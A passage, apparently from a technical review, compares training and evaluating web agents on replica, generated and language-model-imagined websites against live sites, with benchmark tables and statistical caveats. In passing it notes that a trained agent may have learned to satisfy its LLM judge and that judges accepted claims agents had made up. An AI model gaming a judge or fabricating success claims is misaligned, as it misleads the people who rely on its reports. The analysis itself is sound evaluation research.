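Other companies also want such practice environments. Amazon's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents* describes high-fidelity "gyms" that its Artificial General Intelligence Lab is building so that agents can rehearse simple actions until they perform them reliably. TechRepublic's *Tech Giants Build Fake Amazon and Gmail to Train AI Agents* (2025) says Amazon, Google and Microsoft make exact replicas of popular sites, although Microsoft's copies for Fara-1.5 reproduce a site's main features and differ visibly from the original. heise's *Learning environments for training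 AI agents* reports that many start-ups are also trying to build such environments.

### WebHarbor: practice on copies or on live sites

WebHarbor's experiment has a stronger comparison than Fara-1.5's. In *OpenWebRL* (June 2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on live websites. They first had it copy 412 successful attempts by a much larger model. It then practised on about 2,100 tasks across 704 live sites, where the system had to cope with pop-ups, blocked visits and network failures.

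The WebHarbor team kept the same starting checkpoint (the model after it had been trained to copy those 412 attempts), algorithm, actions and reward, but replaced the live sites and their tasks with replicas and new tasks. The reward came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which judged each attempt from the final answer, the list of actions and three recent screenshots. The team recorded the database verifiers' verdicts but didn't train on them. The experiment therefore tests the replicas as a place to practise, but not the more reliable rewards they make possible.

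The full collection has 3,518 tasks. About two-thirds ask for information, and nearly a third require a login. The team kept some of the material out of training:

- all 15 WebVoyager sites
- 15 other sites
- a fifth of the tasks on each of the remaining 123 sites.

This left 2,288 training tasks. The team also excluded Online-Mind2Web's original tasks, but all 123 training sites are copies of sites that Online-Mind2Web uses. Online-Mind2Web therefore mostly tests the model with new tasks on familiar sites, while WebVoyager tests it on sites whose copies it hadn't trained on. Even WebVoyager's sites may not have been entirely new to the model, because the 412 earlier demonstrations covered 70 popular live websites.

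| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.6% | 32.0% |
| Starting checkpoint | 60.2% | 47.0% |
| After training on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% |
| After training on replicas | 81.2% | 70.4% |

On these figures, training on copies was at least as useful as training on the live web. But the WebHarbor team ran only the tests in the last row. They took the other three rows from Yang and colleagues, who published them five months earlier, and websites change a good deal in that time.

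The WebHarbor team also excluded invalid attempts, such as those that ended at a CAPTCHA. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring an agent's skill, but it raises the score. If an agent completes 56 of 100 tasks and the sites block it on another 20, its success rate is 56% if the blocked tasks count and 70% if they don't. The team reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. At that rate, an agent couldn't score above 62% if blocked tasks counted as failures, so the live-trained model's 67.0% must come from fewer blocks or from a similar exclusion. Either way, the two models' scores probably cover different sets of tasks.

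The 3.4-point lead on Online-Mind2Web would be too small to show which model is better even under identical conditions. With all 300 tasks, the 95% interval for the lead would run from about −4 to 11 points. The 7.1-point lead on WebVoyager is too large to be sampling error alone, but differences in date and excluded tasks could account for some of it.

A smaller comparison avoids much of this problem. On Online-Mind2Web, 139 tasks were valid for all three trained models, and 128 of those involved finding information. On these 128, the model trained on replicas scored 15.1 points higher than the starting checkpoint. This gain is well below the 23.4 points in the table, but both models were measured on the same tasks. It is good evidence that training on replicas helps on live sites. It is still unclear whether it helps more than training on live sites.

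### Smaller gains where programs do the scoring

The gains are very different on the other tests in *WebHarbor*. The next table shows how much each kind of training changed the model's scores from the starting checkpoint, and who or what judged success.

| Test | Judge | Trained on live sites | Trained on replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4.1 | +13.9 points | +21.0 points |
| Online-Mind2Web | o4-mini, another OpenAI model | +20.0 | +23.4 |
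| WebHarbor's own test set | A language-model agent | −9.8 | +6.0 |
| WebHarbor's own test set | Programs that inspect the result | −9.4 | +0.9 |
| WebArena, automatic login | Programs that inspect the result | −5.7 | +2.7 |
| WebArena, agent logs in | Programs that inspect the result | −4.4 | +4.9 |

On new tasks in the replicas, the success rate measured by the database verifiers rose only from 29.1% to 30.0% after training on more than 2,000 tasks of the same kind. That is about three more successes in 306 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 86.7% of the tasks through the same browser interface, so most of them are feasible. It is odd that the model gained so little in the simulation but more than 20 points on live sites.

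One possible reason is that the model learned to satisfy a judge. GPT-4.1 provided the reward during training and also scores WebVoyager, so an agent that learned to write convincing final answers would do well on both. The gain on WebHarbor's test set is also larger when measured by the agent judge than by the programs. But Online-Mind2Web uses a different judge and shows a gain just as large.

The kind of task may matter more. Most tasks on the live benchmarks involve looking something up. Many of those on WebHarbor and WebArena require the agent to log in, fill in a form or change something, and one mistake in a long series of steps is enough to fail. A model could therefore get much better at finding information without improving much at these tasks.

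The table also shows that training on live sites made the model worse than its starting checkpoint on all four tests in the simulated and self-hosted sites. Its training tasks couldn't safely include purchases or account changes, and it may have lost some ability to do such things. The model trained on replicas kept that ability and perhaps improved on it. Its lead over the live-trained model was largest on WebHarbor tasks that involved authentication (13.3 points) or moving between several pages (12.6 points), and on WebArena tasks that involved transactions (21.4 points). These results are a stronger argument for replicas than the replica-trained model's narrow lead on live sites.

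### Logging in on WebArena

WebHarbor's training data contains none of WebArena's self-hosted sites. An episode normally starts with the agent already logged in. WebHarbor ran 226 tasks this way, then reran them with the account details in the instruction, so that the agent had to log in.

| Model | Automatic login | Agent logs in | Fewer tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.3% | 15.5% | 4 |
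| Starting checkpoint | 26.1% | 21.2% | 11 |
| Trained on live sites | 20.4% | 16.8% | 8 |
| Trained on replicas | 28.8% | 26.1% | 6 |

*WebHarbor* attributes its model's smaller loss to practice with logins on the replicas, but the figures don't really support this. The base model had no such practice and lost the fewest tasks, although it had also solved the fewest to begin with. The replica-trained model lost only two fewer tasks than the live-trained one. On the forum, it fell from seven successes to one out of 26, while on GitLab its success rate rose from 25.0% to 30.4%. Having to log in shouldn't make GitLab easier, so chance must play a large part.

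The overall lead over the live-trained model is more convincing, at 8.4 points with automatic login and 9.3 without. The lead over the starting checkpoint is 2.7 points with automatic login and 4.9 without, and with 226 tasks either could be chance. The results therefore show that training on replicas produced better WebArena scores than training on live sites, but not whether it improved on the starting checkpoint.

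### VeriEnv: copies without human repair

WebHarbor's review took hundreds of hours. VeriEnv, the system in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (March 2026), leaves the whole job to a coding agent. The agent receives screenshots of a site, writes a working copy with a database, then tests and repairs the copy. This took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 per site on average, including creating the tasks. Each task comes with a short program that computes the correct answer from the copy's data.

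The savings came with lower quality. The coding agent failed to produce a usable copy of 39 of 136 sites, often because it left out something basic, such as a script to start the server. Four graduate students checked a sample of the usable copies. Search worked properly in 81% of cases and filters in 88%, and the automatic verdict on a task was correct only 76% of the time. Most wrong verdicts occurred because a reset had filled the database with different random content, so the stored answer no longer matched.

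The researchers still found that training on these copies carried over to other sites. They had two small models attempt tasks on 97 copies and trained each model on its own successful attempts. They excluded sites that appear in the tests from the training, then tested the models on a smaller version of WebArena and on 220 Online-Mind2Web tasks whose live sites didn't block agents.

| Model | WebArena before | WebArena after | Live sites before | Live sites after |
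|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.9% | 13.9% | 13.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% | 12.7% | 11.4% | 24.5% |

Both models improved on unfamiliar live sites, by 7.3 and 13.2 points, even though they learned from their own attempts rather than a stronger model's. Qwen3-4B's gain came almost entirely from tasks of medium difficulty, and it did slightly worse on the hardest ones. Training on a large existing collection of demonstrations brought the Llama model to 24.1%, almost the same score, but that collection overlaps with the benchmark. The same collection made Qwen3-4B slightly worse.

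A weak model can therefore still learn something useful from imperfect copies, though these models started from much lower scores than those in the other two projects. A weak model may need only basic practice with searching and navigating, which a rough copy can provide. A stronger model has to learn from longer tasks, where a broken filter or a wrong verdict is more likely to interfere.

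## Websites generated in bulk and pages imagined by a language model

Small models improved on live websites after practising on VeriEnv's rough copies, which suggests that a practice site doesn't have to match its original closely. Some researchers therefore skip copying and have coding agents invent thousands of websites, or have a language model make up each page as the agent being trained moves through the site. They count on variety to prepare the agent for the real web. Agents trained on invented sites get better on live ones, but an invented site can have hidden faults that make its tasks impossible, and a model that makes up pages can show an agent succeeding where it would fail in a real browser.

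### From a list of skills to a website

For Weblica, Kar and colleagues generated sites to cover particular skills:

1. A 32-billion-parameter model attempts the tasks in Online-Mind2Web on live sites.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 studies the screenshots of its successes and failures and lists the skills involved, such as opening a drop-down menu. The list has 19,721 entries, merged into 144 groups such as date selection and map interaction.
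3. The system combines a skill with one of 1,160 kinds of website and one of 961 visual styles. It might ask for date selection on a minimalist site for a yoga studio.
4. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes the site and at least ten tasks for it. An image generator supplies the pictures.
5. Claude Code opens the site in a browser, takes screenshots and fixes what looks wrong.

Without the random subjects and styles, the sites came out much alike. Some sites are deliberately awkward to use. One is cluttered with pop-ups and advertising banners, and some tasks require the keyboard instead of the mouse.

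The sites have no server program or database. When an agent puts something in a cart, a script on the page saves it in the browser's storage. An action and the resulting screenshot take 50 to 150 milliseconds, compared with about 1.5 seconds before. Training as a whole ran only 30 to 40% faster, presumably because running the model takes much of the time.

Kar and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide whether an attempt succeeded. It judges the screenshots and actions against a list of criteria for each task, instead of checking the stored data. On an invented site for tracking pain, for example, the agent had to search for one medicine, clear the search and add another, and GPT-4o checked nine criteria. Its judgments agreed with people's in 88% of cases. This method allows open-ended tasks, but it is less reliable than checking a simulation's stored data could be.

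### The gain on live websites

The training collection has 2,560 sites with 44,227 tasks, about 17 per site. Reinforcement learning used 10,000 of the tasks. The next table shows how many points models of three sizes gained from the full training.

| Test | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | 10.8 | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| DeepShop (live) | 14.7 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
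| WebTailBench (live) | 8.8 | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| New generated sites | 20.1 | 12.6 | 13.7 |

The largest model gained an average of 10.8 points on the live benchmarks, not far below the 13.7 it gained on generated sites it hadn't seen. The list of skills came from Online-Mind2Web's tasks, which could have favoured that benchmark. But the gains on the other two are about as large, so this probably explains little of the improvement.

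The improvement may not come entirely from the generated sites, because the models first learned from a larger model's demonstrations. *MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a later Apple project, helps to separate the effects of the two stages. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of web demonstrations of the same size and origin, which raised its Online-Mind2Web score only from 26.5% to 27.0%. Adding demonstrations from phones, desktops and other tools brought the score to 30.0%, and reinforcement learning on Weblica's generated sites then raised it to 39.8%. With 300 tasks, the 95% interval for that last gain is about 2 to 17 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from practice on the generated sites.

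This practice improved the model's decisions more than its ability to find a given element in a screenshot. Its score on ScreenSpot-v2, which tests that ability, rose only from 94.0% to 94.5%.

Invented sites are not clearly better than other sources of training data. MolmoWeb-8B, which learned from over 100,000 generated attempts and 30,000 human demonstrations, averages 42.4% on the three live benchmarks, compared with 35.6% for Weblica's model. But MolmoWeb had at least 100 steps per task, including retries, compared with 30 for Weblica's model. Kar and colleagues point out that their model reaches 47.6% with two attempts, but that figure counts a task as solved if either attempt succeeds.

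### More sites or more tasks per site

Kar and colleagues varied the kind of environment, the training stages and the model size, but didn't test whether developers with a fixed budget should generate more sites or more tasks for each site.

Their comparison with recorded websites suggests that the number of sites is not decisive. They drew 10,000 tasks from each collection. The recordings come with roughly one task each, so those tasks covered nearly 10,000 real websites, while the generated tasks covered at most 2,560 invented ones. The model trained on generated sites still did better on Online-Mind2Web and WebTailBench, and the model trained on recordings led on DeepShop only by about as much as repeated runs vary. One site that can respond to any action may be as useful for training as several recordings that respond to only a few. Early attempts to mix the two kinds brought no further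 improvement.

In Microsoft's *Echoverse*, by contrast, adding environments helped and adding demonstrations did not. But that project had 12 environments, and another site may help much less when there are already thousands.

### Generated phones and desktops

Gao and colleagues extended the method from websites to whole operating systems. Coding agents, with some human guidance, first built four imitation systems with their main apps, all of which run in a browser. The researchers drew a set of skills from recordings of people and agents using phones and computers. For each group of skills, an agent copied one of the four systems and adapted it, for instance by adding a checkout to a shopping app. Each copy belongs to an invented person with their own contacts, messages and photos. This produced 3,348 environments with about 16,300 tasks, or about five per environment.

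They trained two 8-billion-parameter models in these environments. One was the unmodified base model, and the other had already been trained on demonstrations, many of them recorded in the Android emulator and the virtual computers used for two of the tests.

| Test | Base model | After generated practice | Model with demonstrations | After generated practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New generated phone tasks | 26.9% | 45.6% | 43.1% | 51.9% |
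| AndroidWorld | 47.6% | 60.3% | 63.8% | 59.8% |
| iOSWorld (iPhone tasks) | 2.3% | 18.8% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| New generated desktop tasks | 39.3% | 67.9% | 50.0% | 66.4% |
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop tasks) | 33.9% | 38.6% | 42.6% | 39.4% |

AndroidWorld and OSWorld both run real operating systems and programs, so the base model's gains on them show that skills learned in generated environments can transfer to real software. The share of the gain that transfers varies widely. On phones, the model gained 18.7 points in the generated environments and 12.7 on AndroidWorld. On desktops, it gained 28.6 points in the generated environments but only 4.7 on OSWorld. The training covered only phones and desktops. The model's score on live websites also rose, from 26.5% to 30.2%, but that difference could be chance.

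After practicing on generated screens, the model that had already been trained on demonstrations scored higher on other generated screens but lower on AndroidWorld and OSWorld. The 4-point drop on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the practice helped on either benchmark. Reinforcement learning in the real emulator and virtual computers brought the same model to 66.7% on AndroidWorld and 48.3% on OSWorld, though that training had the advantage of using the same systems as the tests.

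Both models improved considerably in the iPhone results, although no demonstrations came from a real iPhone. Gao and colleagues conclude that generated environments help when there is little real data and lose their advantage when there is plenty, which fits all their results.

### Faults that a screenshot doesn't show

Claude Code checks the appearance and function of its own sites, but coding agents judge their own work leniently. A screenshot can show that a button exists without showing that it saves anything. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often such faults occur in 500 generated sites for shopping, social media, banking, education, healthcare and government. Before any repairs, the average site had 12.4 faults, and only 48.6% of the tasks were possible.

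In one task, the agent had to order a wireless mouse for under $30. The shop looked plausible, but no agent could have completed the order.

| Fault | What was wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Broken navigation | There was no cart page | Add one and link it to the product and checkout pages |
| Inconsistent information | The mouse cost $24.99 in the list and $34.99 on its own page | Show the database price everywhere |
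| Missing update | "Add to cart" changed the page but not the stored cart | Make the button update the cart |
| Impossible goal | The verifier looked for a placed order, but no button placed one | Add a working order button |

Faulty content, such as "TBD" in a price field, is more common but often harmless.

A program first confirms that every link leads somewhere, every page is reachable and every value on a page has a matching database field. Four checkers based on GPT-4 then assess the layout, the content, the consistency between pages and whether the tasks are possible. For each task, the system searches for a sequence of actions that completes it. One fault can cause another, so a price conflict, for example, triggers a new check of the tasks that depend on that price. The system repairs the most serious faults first, unless another repair has to come before them, and then rechecks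 only the affected parts.

| Method of checking | Possible tasks | Minutes per site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | |
| Fixed rules only | 53.2% | 0.5 |
| One language model looking for everything | 70.4% | 12 |
| Majority vote of five such checks | 79.6% | 35 |
| Full system | 94.8% | 18 |

The fixed rules help little because a site can have working links and valid data but still lack a step that the task requires. Using several checkers together also matters more than the amount of checking. A reduced version of the system reached 87.4% with about the same number of tokens as the single model.

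The search for possible tasks also guides the repairs, so the 94.8% figure could be too high. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a second search program, which found that 92.9% of a sample of tasks were possible. When they tried some of the tasks themselves, 91.7% were possible.

### Agents trained on repaired sites

Impossible tasks are worse for training an agent than hard ones. A broken order button, like the faulty guest-count control in *Echoverse*, leads reinforcement learning to discourage the correct actions.

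Zhang and colleagues trained a tiny network, with under 10 million parameters, that chooses from a list of the elements on the page. It receives a reward after every step:

reward = success + 0.5 × (change in progress) − 0.2 × (rejected update) − 0.01

"Success" is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Progress is the weighted share of the task's conditions that the site's data meets. A rejected update is an attempted database change that breaks the site's rules. The last term discourages long attempts. Suppose the mouse order has five equally weighted conditions. Putting the right mouse in the cart meets one more of them, so progress rises by 0.2 and the step earns 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.09. In the unrepaired shop, the same click would earn −0.01 because the button never updated the cart.

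On generated sites it hadn't seen, the agent completed 58.7% of tasks. That fell to 38.5% without the checker for impossible tasks, and to 42.6% without the progress reward. When the researchers put individual faults back into repaired sites, missing buttons and inaccessible forms did the most damage, though faulty content was more common.

These faults may do less harm in Weblica, because its training method discards any task on which all of the agent's attempts fail. An impossible task then wastes computing time but doesn't teach the agent anything wrong, as long as the judge marks every failed attempt as a failure. The method doesn't protect against a fault that ruins only some of the attempts at a task.

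Zhang and colleagues also tested the tiny agents on three existing benchmarks without further training.

| Training | WebArena (180 tasks) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only at the end | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, reward at every step | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

Better practice sites led to better results on all three benchmarks. On WebArena, the 2.3-point gain from repairs alone is within the margin of error, and the gain from combining repairs with the progress reward is clearer. All three benchmarks are simulated or self-hosted, so they don't measure the effect on live websites. The agents also received each page as text with a list of possible actions, so they never had to find a button on a screen.

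### Pages that nobody wrote

A language model can also replace the website. Given the text of the current page and the agent's action, it writes the next page. If the agent clicks "Add to cart", the model writes a page with the item in the cart. Researchers can then invent any task without building a site for it. But no database keeps track of the cart, so the item stays there only if the model keeps including it.

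Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the work between fixed code and a language model. In their own system, code handles ordinary clicks and scrolling. The model handles only actions that should change the stored data, such as placing an order, and a program checks each change before saving it.

| Simulator | Match with a reference version | Tokens per episode | Episodes per hour |
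|---|---|---|---|
| Language model at every step | 97.1% | 22,400 | 210 |
| Language model for data changes, without checks | 88.2% | 3,600 | |
| Language model for data changes, with checks | 96.3% | 3,900 | 1,820 |
| Fixed code, with no data changes | 71.5% | | |

Calling a model at every step was slightly more faithful but allowed only about a ninth as many episodes per hour. The checks added little overhead and were worthwhile, since a tenth of the unchecked changes broke the site's rules. These figures come from sites whose pages already existed, so a model that has to invent everything may make more mistakes.

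### Imagined practice, tested in a browser

In *ADVSIM2REAL*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent entirely on imagined pages. WebWorld-14B, a model trained on real web interactions, wrote each new page. Another model wrote the tasks and their opening pages, and its reward was highest for tasks that the agent solved about half the time. If the agent solves a share p of its attempts, the basic reward is 1 − 2 × |p − ½|, so three successes in six attempts give 1, five give about 0.33, and six or none give 0. To keep its reward high, the task-writing model has to write harder tasks as the agent improves.

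The test had 150 form-filling tasks on pages the researchers had written. They ran the tasks both in the imagined environment and as working pages in a real Chromium browser, three times each. In the browser, a program checked the submitted values and whether the agent had changed protected fields or pressed forbidden buttons. After three rounds of training, the success rate in the browser had risen from 25.6% to 44.4%, though the gain depended heavily on the skill.

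| Skill | Tasks | Gain in the browser |
|---|---|---|
| Following a reference from one record to another | 27 | 27.2 points |
| Making corrections, then reviewing and saving in order | 38 | 25.4 |
| Applying rules to a record | 45 | 20.0 |
| Calculating a value, such as a total | 20 | 11.7 |
| Choosing the cheapest option that meets every condition | 20 | 0 |

The agent mainly learned to submit the form, which it failed to do in 16.2% of attempts before training and 2.0% afterwards. Half of its attempts after training still ended with at least one wrong entry.

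On imagined pages, a language model judged the same agent successful in 74.9% of attempts before training and 79.3% after, a gain of 4.4 points compared with 18.9 in the browser. The simulated score alone would have made the training look ineffective and the agent much more reliable than it was.

To see where the two environments disagree, the researchers matched their results by task and run.

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
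|---|---|---|
| Successful in both | 23.1% | 42.9% |
| Successful only on imagined pages | 51.8% | 36.4% |
| Successful only in the browser | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Unsuccessful in both | 22.7% | 19.1% |

Even after training, nearly half of the successes on imagined pages had no matching success in the browser. The gap was clearest in tasks that required choosing the cheapest suitable option. The judge accepted between 40.0% and 58.3% of these attempts on imagined pages, depending on the stage of training, but no attempt in the browser passed.

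The judge's leniency explains only part of this gap. The same judge reviewed the browser attempts and accepted 49.8% of them after training, 5 points more than the strict check did. Most of the 35-point gap therefore comes from changing the environment. The imagined pages sometimes showed values that the agent had never entered, and they accepted badly formatted commands that the browser rejected. The format of the observations also changed, and Hashmi and colleagues didn't measure these causes separately.

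The browser gain is strong evidence that practice on imagined pages can teach an agent to operate working forms. But the researchers made the browser pages themselves, and 50 of the 150 tasks were close variants of eight others, so the result doesn't show how well the agent would do on a live website.

### From text to screenshots

Imagined pages are usually text, and even on a site written in code, text takes less computation for a model to process than screenshots. WebShop's agents used a program that converted Amazon's pages into text, but an agent on a phone may have only the screen. In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, Xu and Wang (2026) studied how agents perform when they practise on text and then have to rely on screenshots. They ran both stages in MobileGym, the simulated phone, where an attempt with screenshots took about seven times as much GPU time as one with text.

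During practice, the agent received an exact list of everything on the screen, from top to bottom. During the test, a small vision model produced that list from a screenshot. On the same tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 87.5% with the exact list to 43.0% with the vision model's version.

The reader got about a quarter of the elements wrong, mostly by leaving them out, and listed the rest in a different order. Both problems lowered the success rate. The errors also tended to repeat. If the reader got an element wrong once, it got it wrong again in another episode 73.2% of the time, compared with 30.9% if the errors had been independent. An agent that has learned to cope with occasional mistakes still can't tap a button that the reader always misses.

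Xu and Wang compared several ways to use about 2,000 screenshots.

| Use of the screenshots | Success on screenshots |
|---|---|
| None | 43.0% |
| Add random errors to the practice text, at the reader's error rates | 52.0% |
| Train the agent on the reader's lists | 55.6% |
| Teach the agent to choose the right action despite the reader's errors | 67.2% |
| Store the exact text and look it up when a screen repeats | 69.4% |
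| Train the reader to produce the exact text | 80.9% |

Training the reader worked best, and it also helped other agents that had practised in text, even though those agents were unchanged. A reader twice the size without this training brought the success rate to only 48.9%.

The lookup result shows that the simulator's regularity helped, since over a third of the test screens were identical to a stored screenshot. Such matches would be much rarer on a phone with new messages and changing recommendations. But the trained reader also made few errors on new screens from familiar apps, so it had learned more than a set of stored answers.

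Training the reader helped less on unfamiliar apps. When Xu and Wang left either WeChat or the Clock app out of the training, the reader's error rate on the missing app still fell from 26.3% to 7.6%, but the agent's success rate on it was 70.4%, no better than the 73.6% with the untrained reader. When the training included those apps, the success rate was 94.0%. An agent that has practised in text may therefore need a reader trained on the apps it will use. The simulator automatically supplies the exact text for each screenshot, but for a commercial app somebody would have to extract the text or write it by hand.

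## Do scores on simulated sites predict scores on live ones?

A company choosing between agents would prefer to test them on simulated sites, where a wrong order costs nothing, but it needs to know whether the best agent there would also be the best on live sites, and how often it would fail on them. Since WebShop's trial on Amazon and eBay, two more studies have compared several agents on both kinds of site. In both studies, the agents ranked in the same order on simulated and live sites, but one study tested only three agents and the other four. Six of the seven simulated scores were higher than the live ones, by 4 to 19 points. Some of that gap comes from faults in the live tests.

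### WebArena's tasks and its verifier

WebArena is the best-known test on self-hosted sites. Its 812 tasks use a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, GitLab and a map, and some involve more than one site. In one task, the agent must create a file in a GitLab project listing the addresses of the five newest posts in a forum. Yuan and colleagues list early scores of 14.4% for GPT-4 and 78.2% for people.

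No agent is likely to reach 100%, because many of the tasks are faulty. In *WebChoreArena*, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) excluded the map tasks and examined the 229 of the remaining 684 that three different agents had all failed. They found errors in the instruction, stored answer or scoring of 134 tasks, about a fifth of the 684. One task asks the agent to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. The stored answer is that this is impossible, because the shop can't sort by rating and has too many products to check, so an agent that bought a product with a perfect rating failed. The map has also had problems since April 2025, including searches that return nothing.

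These faults limit scores to about 80%, which makes strong agents hard to tell apart. Miyai and colleagues found only small differences in WebArena scores among Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

The choice of verifier can also change the result. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison between human judgments and the official program's scores on a sample of WebArena attempts.

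| Model | Success according to people | Success according to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

The program scored every model too low and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, putting Qwen ahead. The percentages suggest fewer than 80 attempts per model, so the reversal could be due to chance. But the program missed almost half of Claude's successes and only about a tenth of Qwen's. A simulated score can therefore be a poor guide to live performance even if the simulated site is perfectly realistic.

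### WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web

WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, including Allrecipes, Amazon and Google Flights. It adapted some tasks from the Mind2Web collection and used a language model to write more. By early 2025, several companies were reporting success rates of about 90% on the benchmark.

Xue and colleagues doubted that agents were as capable as reported, so they built one that could only write a Google query, open one of the results and look for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. A high score on WebVoyager is therefore weak evidence that an agent can use a site's filters and forms.

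They also tested WebVoyager's automatic judge, a language model that is given the screenshots and the agent's final answer. With GPT-4o as the model, its verdicts matched human ones on only 73.9% of attempts, mainly because it accepted claims that agents had made up.

Their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. To build it, they checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated demonstrations. They kept or rewrote some of the rest, added tasks from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones. Tasks that take a person at most five steps count as easy, and those that take at least 11 count as hard. The simple search agent solved 22% of a sample, including nearly half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones.

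The new judge ignores the agent's final answer. It lists what the task requires, picks out the screenshots that matter, and uses those and the agent's actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini, it agreed with people on 85.7% of attempts, and its success rates were off by 3.8 points on average. With GPT-4o, it overstated the success of all six agents in the study, by 7.8 points on average.

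Human judges found that OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28% and 31%, including Browser Use, an open-source agent whose developers had reported about 90% on WebVoyager. Browser Use's scores on two live benchmarks thus differed by about 60 points, a much larger gap than either study found between simulated and live sites.

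Scores have risen since then. *WebHarbor*, from November 2026, lists results for 14 agents, including these:

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.6% | 57.7% |
| Google's computer-use preview | 88.6% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 44.8% |
| 4B model trained on WebHarbor's replicas | 81.2% | 70.4% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| 4B model trained on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% |
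| OpenAI's computer-use preview | 70.9% | 58.3% |

The figures leave out invalid attempts and don't include the strongest models of late 2026. For example, *WebHarbor* reports GPT-6 Astra's score on the replicas but not on the live sites.

Across all 14 agents, Spearman's correlation between the two live benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, is only about 0.47. A simulation that ranked these agents exactly as WebVoyager does would therefore have the same moderate correlation with Online-Mind2Web. Some of the disagreement is probably due to differences in how researchers ran the tests. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that published scores often come from different agent programs, and that some companies change the model behind a name without notice.

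Both benchmarks also cover only part of what people do online. None of the Online-Mind2Web tasks requires a login, and only one WebVoyager task explicitly asks the agent to sign in. The benchmarks therefore provide almost no live scores to compare with simulated scores on purchases and account changes, which simulated sites can include safely.

### Three agents on simulated and live chores

Miyai and colleagues wrote 532 tedious tasks for WebArena's sites, such as adding up the comments on a forum's top 40 posts. People completed about half of them. The researchers also wrote 70 tedious tasks for live websites and ran three models on both sets.

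| Model | Simulated chores | Live chores | 95% interval for the live score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | 2% to 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | 16% to 36% |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | 22% to 43% |

The three agents rank in the same order on simulated and live sites, but that would happen by chance one time in six. GPT-4o is clearly the weakest on live sites. GPT-5 leads Gemini there by only five tasks, and if the two results are treated as independent, the interval for that lead runs from about −8 to 22 points, so the live test can't confirm which of the two is better.

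Gemini and GPT-5 both scored about two-thirds as high on live sites as on simulated ones. That ratio isn't a reliable conversion rate, because the live chores were separate tasks on other websites, and Miyai and colleagues don't describe any attempt to match their difficulty. The choice of tasks can change scores a great deal even when the sites stay the same. GPT-4o scored 42.8% on WebArena's original tasks but at most 6.8% on the new chores, a drop of at least 36 points, compared with GPT-5's 17-point drop from the simulated chores to the live ones.

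Miyai and colleagues consider the live test a poor way to track progress. Pages changed so often that answers were hard to verify, and many sites blocked the agents.

### Four agents on WebVoyager's sites and their replicas

The WebHarbor team's comparison is closer, because the simulated sites are replicas of the live ones.

| Agent | Live WebVoyager | Replicas of the same sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
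| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 |

All six pairs of agents are in the same order, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. But even a mediocre test usually does better than chance when it compares strong agents with weak ones.

The perfect match is also fragile, because the top three agents score within 4 points of one another on the replicas and a repeat of the test could easily reorder them. Even if each had attempted 643 tasks, as many as WebVoyager has, the 95% interval for the difference between two such scores would be about ±5 points. On the live sites, their scores span 18 points. A company that saw only the replica scores might choose GPT-5.1 over Orchard-4B because it was cheaper or faster, without knowing how much lower it scored on the live sites.

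Both columns in this comparison cover the same websites, but the tasks may differ. The team instructed the coding agent that built the replicas to reuse suitable WebVoyager tasks word for word and then add others, and *WebHarbor* doesn't specify whether the live tests included the added tasks. The 52.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B equals a figure that the team took from an earlier paper for its other results, so the team may not have run all the live tests itself.

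When the tasks match, an agent can score almost the same on simulated and live sites, as GPT-5 did on *ShopGym*'s copied and real shops. This result covers only one model and one kind of site, but it shows that simulated scores aren't necessarily much higher than live ones.

### Why live scores are lower

Simulated sites usually leave out difficulties found on live sites, such as cookie notices, slow servers and changing pages. A better agent could cope with most of these, so the failures they cause should count in live test scores.

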